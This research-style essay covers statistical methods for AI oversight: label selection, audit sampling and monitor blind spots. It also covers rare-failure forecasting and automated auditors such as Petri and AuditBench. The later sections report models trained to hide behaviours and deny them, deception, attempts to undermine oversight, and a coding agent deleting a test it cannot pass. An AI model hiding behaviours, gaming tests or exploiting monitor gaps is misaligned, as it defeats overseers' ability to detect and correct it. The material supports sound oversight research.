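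In an arena where the agent could fall off the edge, training caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than a standard reinforcement learning method. Most of the remaining events were contractors' mistakes while exploring. The agent collected two of the three apples on average. Rahtz and colleagues also retrained everything without the contractors' unsafe runs, and the finished agent was about as safe. In this arena, at least, people's ratings could teach the agent to avoid falls without any falls in the generative model's training data.

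### Improving the policy and finding its failures

The comparisons that improve a policy fastest may not be the ones that reveal its failures. Melikidze and colleagues have the clearest evidence that the same labels can be good for training a policy but bad for training a reward model. Always comparing a small Qwen model with a large one produced the best policy of any selection rule in the table, but also the worst reward model, far worse than the one produced by random selection. They attribute this to the lack of variety in the comparisons. A policy can improve a great deal by learning to write more like the larger model, but a reward model trained only on comparisons between those two models has little basis for judging other outputs.

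The timing of labelling raises a similar conflict. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Kim and colleagues show that online training can reach the same accuracy with fewer labels if the batches shrink after the first round and the last one is sized to give the precision needed. This schedule suits a policy that moves steadily towards a fixed target, but it collects few new labels in the middle rounds, when the policy may start exploiting a new error in the reward model.

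Most of these experiments also didn't measure whether people were shown rare failures, which is what matters for oversight. Reddy and colleagues counted how many unsafe states the reward model recognised. Oh and colleagues measured win rates and benchmark accuracy, and Zhao and Jun measured how well a reward model predicted people's choices. A selection rule could do well on any of these measures without ever showing people a rare failure, or do badly while showing them several.

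Some protection can require little sacrifice, though. Suppose a developer with 10,000 labels uses 1,000 on outputs from the reference model and the rest on outputs from the current policy. In the example with β = 0.25, people would see the underrated good answer about ten times instead of almost certainly never, and the overrated bad output 144 times instead of 160. The policy would have 10% fewer fresh outputs to learn from, which would increase the statistical error by about 5% if it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A developer who valued labels only by how much they raised the policy's average score would have little reason to accept that increase in order to see the good answer ten times.

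## Choosing what to audit

Overseers can choose audit cases differently from training cases, because an audit only has to reveal failures, while training labels have to improve the policy. Overseers usually want to know how often failures occur and whether there are kinds that nobody has seen. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often failures occur, but reviewers find new kinds faster by checking cases where they expect failures.

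### One sample for two purposes

Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, measured the conflict between good training data and a fair estimate. They simulated a person labelling 200 Amazon reviews in batches of ten, with a new classifier trained after each batch. In the task of recognising reviews of books, uncertainty sampling produced a classifier with an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for random sampling.

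The researchers knew these scores because they had set aside 10,000 other labelled reviews. A real user would have only the 200 labels for estimating performance. With uncertainty sampling, that estimate was more than 0.1 too low, probably because the sample was full of hard cases. The user would have concluded that the better classifier was the worse one. The estimate can also be too high, as it was after every batch in a task where only 6% of reviews were positive examples (reviews of films and television).

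Levonian and colleagues then chose two of every ten reviews at random and used only those to estimate performance. This reduced the bias, but the estimate varied more because it depended on 40 labels instead of 200.

They also tried keyword search, using queries such as "Oscar" and "actress" from five data scientists. Searching only until the sample contained two positive examples raised the F1 score on the film and television task from 0.67 to 0.72 with uncertainty sampling, and from 0.26 to 0.34 with random sampling. But searching also made the early performance estimates too high. An overseer who searches for suspected failures faces the same problem, since the share of failures among the search results doesn't show how common they are elsewhere.

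### Weighting by the chance of review

Overseers can review some outputs more often than others and still get a fair estimate, provided they know each output's inclusion probability p. The inverse-probability estimator counts each failure that reviewers find as 1/p failures:

estimated number of failures = sum of 1/p over the failures found.

A failure with p = 0.1 has a one-in-ten chance of adding 10 to the total and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds 1 on average. A failure with any other p above zero also adds 1 on average, so the estimate is correct on average however uneven the selection is. If p is zero, the failure can never add anything, so the estimate will be too low, and no one can tell this from the sample.

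A very small p causes a different problem by making the estimate highly variable. If the selections are independent, its variance is the sum of (1/p − 1) over all existing failures. For 100 failures, the standard error is 30 when p = 0.1, about 100 when p = 0.01, and about 1,000 when p = 0.0001. In the last case, about 99 audits out of 100 find nothing and give an estimate of zero, while the remaining one usually finds a single failure and gives an estimate of 10,000.

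### The same weights in training

Importance-weighted active learning uses this correction to train a classifier. In the algorithm of Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, examples arrive one at a time, and each goes through four steps:

1. Calculate a probability p of requesting a label, based on the example and the labels so far.
2. Request the label with that probability.
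3. If a person supplies it, add the example to the training data with a weight of 1/p.
4. Refit the classifier to the weighted data.

On average, a classifier's weighted error rate on these data equals its true error rate. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if p never falls below some fixed minimum, the method is consistent, meaning that with enough examples it converges to the best classifier available, even if that classifier makes mistakes. Uncertainty sampling has no such guarantee, and in the four-group example it never labelled anything in group B. With a minimum of 0.1, people would label about five of the 50 group B examples in the first 1,000. Each would count as ten, so the group would influence the classifier in proportion to its size.

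A low minimum makes the weighted error rates unreliable for longer. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of them is wrong by more than

(√2 / p_min) × √[(ln H + ln(2/δ)) / T],

where p_min is the minimum, H is the number of possible classifiers, and T is the number of examples so far, labelled or not. For 1,000 classifiers, a million examples and 95% confidence, this comes to 0.5 percentage points if people label everything. It rises to 5 points with a minimum of 0.1 and to 46 points with a minimum of 0.01.

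Beygelzimer and colleagues also describe a version without a minimum. It sets p to the largest difference in error on the example between any two classifiers that could still be the best, so p is zero where all of these classifiers agree. As with DHM, this does no harm when choosing between the classifiers, but it would be a serious flaw in an audit because mistakes they all share would never enter the estimated failure rate.

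In a test on handwritten 3s and 5s, this version performed about as well as a classifier trained on all the labels while requesting less than a third of them. But the advantage may take time to appear. Levonian and colleagues tried a more recent algorithm that also corrects for its own sampling bias. In the early stage of labelling they studied, it produced classifiers no better than those trained with random sampling and gave worse estimates of their performance.

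A simpler way to give every case a chance of selection is to draw cases at random, with probabilities proportional to the classifier's uncertainty. Jethava (2019), in *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning*, adds a small constant to the calculation so that even cases the classifier is sure about can be drawn. On one of 22 datasets, where the starting labels were unrepresentative, always choosing the most uncertain cases led to 55% accuracy, while random sampling and the weighted draw both reached about 69%. On the other 21 datasets, the methods finished within three points of one another.

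### A budget of 1,000 reviews

Suppose a model produces a million outputs and its overseers can review 1,000 of them. A monitor flags 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures. The other 990,000 contain another 100 failures. The overseers don't know how many failures are in either group, but they recognise every failure they read.

If people review each flagged output with probability p = 0.1 and never review unflagged outputs (p = 0), they find about ten failures. Dividing by 0.1 gives an estimate of about 100 failures among the flagged outputs, give or take 30. The estimate leaves out any failures among the unflagged outputs.

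Stratified review divides the outputs into groups and samples each group at its own rate. With 800 reviews of flagged outputs and 200 of unflagged ones, reviewers find about eight failures, and almost always all of them are in the flagged group. The 200 unflagged outputs have a 98% chance of containing no failures. By the 3/n rule, that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5% among unflagged outputs, or nearly 15,000 failures.

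The inverse-probability estimate is correct on average here but misleading in any one audit. A flagged failure counts as 12.5 failures and an unflagged one as 4,950, so the estimate is around 100, half the true total, in 98 audits out of 100 and around 5,000 in the other two.

| Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Failures found, on average | Unflagged failures still possible if none turn up |
|---|---|---|---|
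| 1,000 | 0 | 10 | no useful limit |
| 800 | 200 | 8 | 14,850 |
| 500 | 500 | 5 | 5,940 |
| 90 | 910 | 1 | 3,260 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2,970 |

Reviewing only flagged outputs finds the most failures. The most stable estimate of the total number of failures comes from the split in the fourth row, which reviews almost entirely unflagged outputs because that group is 99 times as large. Even with that split, the standard error is about 350, while the true total is 200.

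A thousand human reviews can't measure the rate of failures this rare, however the overseers divide them. The 200 reviews of unflagged outputs are still worth doing as a check on the monitor. If the monitor were missing so many failures that they made up 5% of unflagged outputs, reviewers would almost certainly see several. It seems reasonable to miss two of the ten failures in order to rule that out.

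### Adding an automated grader

Suppose an automated grader reads 100,000 outputs chosen at random from the million, about 20 of which are failures. If it flags 80% of failures and wrongly flags one good output in 1,000, it flags about 16 failures and 100 good outputs. People can check all of these and have almost 900 reviews left. Each confirmed failure had a 10% chance of being sampled and an 80% chance of being flagged if it was, so it counts as 1/(0.1 × 0.8) = 12.5 failures. The 16 confirmed failures therefore give an estimate of 200 failures in the million, with a standard error of about 50, which is far more precise than people could manage alone.

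This calculation depends on knowing how many failures the grader misses. Suppose it reads 100,000 outputs and reports no failures of a particular kind. If it catches every such failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.003% on their rate. If it catches only a tenth of them, the limit is 0.03%. If it catches 1%, the limit is 0.3%, the same as if people who miss nothing had read 1,000 outputs and found no such failures. If it can't recognise that kind of failure at all, the absence of reports sets no limit on the rate.

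Overseers could test the grader on the eight failures that people found among the flagged outputs. Even if it recognised all eight, its true recognition rate could be as low as 69% at 95% confidence. The monitor also caught all eight, and a grader with similar instructions may do worse on failures the monitor missed. If the grader recognises 95% of flagged failures and 10% of unflagged ones, it will find about 10.5 of the 20 failures in its sample. An overseer who assumed a rate of 95% for both would estimate 110 failures instead of 200. A fairer test would include failures found without the monitor's help, such as those from user reports, although human reviewers also miss some rare failures.

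### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

A clean sample contains more information than the 3/n rule uses, because some inputs come closer than others to producing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this to predict failures that haven't yet occurred in testing. For each input, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. When this probability is one in 10,000, a single answer will almost never show the behaviour, but sampling many answers, or reading the model's probabilities for a particular answer, can reveal it.

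Small probabilities add up over many inputs. If each of 100,000 inputs has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer shows it, even though no single input looks dangerous.

The forecast extrapolates from the riskiest inputs in the test. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high enough scores

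ln(share of inputs scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The researchers fit a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it. The riskiest of n deployment inputs should get about the score that only one input in n exceeds.

For example, suppose one input in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. On the fitted line it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in inputs:

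| Number of inputs | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The first two rows come from the test and the rest are forecasts. An overseer who saw 1,000 clean answers would learn from the forecast that one of the next 99,000 inputs will probably produce the failure about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 inputs to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 inputs to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all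 the scores. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 whole answers per input and checked them for a keyword that indicated the behaviour. In this test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any input would produce the behaviour in more than half of its answers.

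The method assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Every forecast in the study met this condition, because the researchers drew the test and deployment inputs from the same collection. If users start asking for something new, or attackers adapt to the model, the fitted line no longer applies. The forecast also covers only behaviour that somebody has defined in advance, so it can't reveal unknown kinds of failure.

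### Searching for confident errors

Auditors have to search for new kinds of failure. The best-studied search methods look for errors that a classifier makes with high confidence. The monitor in the budget example is also a classifier, and it may have scored some of the 100 failures it passed as clearly safe.

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people to find web pages that a classifier got wrong. One of their classifiers detected hate speech, which they said makes up less than 0.1% of pages. If such a classifier correctly labels 95% of the pages containing hate speech, someone reading random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one that it had wrongly labeled harmless.

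The researchers' first design paid players a flat bonus for any classifier error they found. Players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged, which were easier to find, and some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then set a separate task for each kind of error and paid more for errors that the classifier was confident about, up to 50 cents each.

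In the final version, the hate speech classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that players submitted, compared with 9% of the pages that reviewers read in a random sample spread evenly over its confidence scores. For an adult content classifier, the figures were 25% and 16%. This comparison favors the players because they could see how the classifier had labeled a page before deciding whether to submit it, and nobody counted the pages they looked at and rejected.

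The kinds of error are more informative than the counts. The classifier was completely confident about a quarter of the errors that players found, while most errors in the random sample were near misses. A model trained to recognise one set of errors did poorly on the other, which suggests that the two methods reached different parts of the web. Players could find only pages they thought to look for, and the probability that they would choose any given page is unknown, so their results can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

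Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the choice of what to review. They take the cases that a classifier confidently assigned to one class and divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence. People first label one case from each group. After that, leaving aside labelling costs and an adjustment for cases already used up, the algorithm picks the group with the highest value of

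share of errors so far + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of labels in total and n is the number from that group. After 50 labels, a group with six errors in 20 would score 0.93. A group with no errors in two would score 1.98, so the algorithm would look there first.

In one test, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of cats that weren't black. It then mislabeled white and brown dogs as cats. The search for errors concentrated on groups such as white chihuahuas and brown dogs and examined few white cats, which the classifier already labeled correctly. The search could not have found cats mislabeled as dogs, because it examined only pictures that the classifier had labeled as cats. Lakkaraju and colleagues also point out that their method does no better than blind search unless errors cluster and the available features distinguish them.

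A search that earns the same reward for every error tends to keep finding the same one. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, ran a similar test with black cats missing from the training pictures. The best policy under the earlier reward returned mostly tabby cats near a cage. Bansal and Weld instead reward a set of discoveries for how much of the data it helps explain:

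value = sum over all cases of the classifier's confidence × similarity to the nearest error found.

Once the search has found an error that resembles 100 other cases, a near-duplicate of it adds almost nothing to the reward, while an error that resembles 60 cases elsewhere adds 60 times the usual amount for a single case. On four datasets, a search using this reward scored 24–46% higher than the earlier algorithm and achieved about 61% of the value a similar search could have reached by knowing where all the errors were. The earlier algorithm was expected to score lower on this measure because it had a different goal, so the greater variety of errors the new search found is clearer evidence of its advantage.

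The new reward gives more credit for an error in a crowded part of the data than for an isolated one. That suits someone who wants to understand a classifier's typical weaknesses, but an overseer who worries about one-in-a-million disasters would have to add a weight for severity, or the search would pass over them in favour of common mistakes. The measure of similarity also has to suit the failures the overseer is looking for. Bansal and Weld compared pictures by their raw pixels and texts by their words, and comparing words would not group together invented citations on different subjects.

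### Automated auditors

Searching an existing collection can find only the failures it contains, whereas an automated auditor creates new situations. In Anthropic's Petri, an AI model receives a short instruction about what to look for, then plays the user and simulates any tools while it talks to the model under test. Another model grades the conversation. Anthropic says it needs automation because the possible behaviours have become too many and too complex for researchers to test by hand. For Petri's first release, Anthropic ran 111 starting instructions on 14 models and reported that they drew out deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests harder for models to recognise.

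To find out what such tools miss, researchers need models with known faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

| What the investigator could use | Runs with a correct guess |
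|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri conversations from its default instructions | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |

Petri did better than ordinary chat on some behaviours and worse on others. The investigator recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's conversations, compared with 17 with chat alone, but it recognised a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the weak overall result to Petri's default instructions, which mostly describe high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. The variety of inputs seems to matter a great deal here too. The investigator did no better than with ordinary chat when it had to write its own texts for the model to continue, but did far better when a second model supplied many different ones.

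These success rates are probably higher than a real audit would achieve, since the investigator knew that every model was hiding something. Most of the best tool's advantage also came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confessing.

A simulated setting can also hide what a model would do with real tools. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes an auditor that works through real coding agents, such as Claude Code, that act on a live system. On a scale of harm and risk, it scored 82.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5, while Petri scored 13.0. Petri still scored only 12.9 when given the same tasks and a stronger auditor model, and the model refused 82.6% of the time. The newer tool's developers made this comparison on their own scale, but the gap is large enough that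 a low Petri score is not good evidence that a coding agent is safe.

Scores also depend heavily on how overseers set up the auditor. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks. They ran 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target and background material. These are the average scores, from 1 to 10, for a single target model, Grok 4.5:

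| Auditor | No extra material | A real codebase | Material from a related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The benchmark material consisted of a short description of the benchmark and records of the target's earlier attempts at it. The description alone produced most of the increase, perhaps because it gave the auditor ideas for tempting the target. When Slater and colleagues repeated the test with another group's scenarios for reward hacking, the increase disappeared. The codebase may have lowered scores by limiting the auditor's choices or by making the target behave better in a more realistic setting. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and the AI judges used throughout the study agreed only moderately with each other.

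None of these scores measures how often the model reward hacks in actual use, because the auditor's choice of scenarios has no known relation to what users ask. Developers still rely on such tools. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

An auditor's discovery can still lead to a measurement. Suppose the auditor finds that a coding agent sometimes deletes a test it can't pass. Overseers can describe this behaviour in the grader's instructions, rerun the grader on the 100,000 random outputs, and have people check what it reports. They can also plant known examples to measure how many it misses. If the agent deletes tests only under pressure that current users never apply, the count of real deletions will be zero. That would be a fair estimate for current use, but the auditor's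 conversation would remain the only evidence of what the agent does under that pressure.
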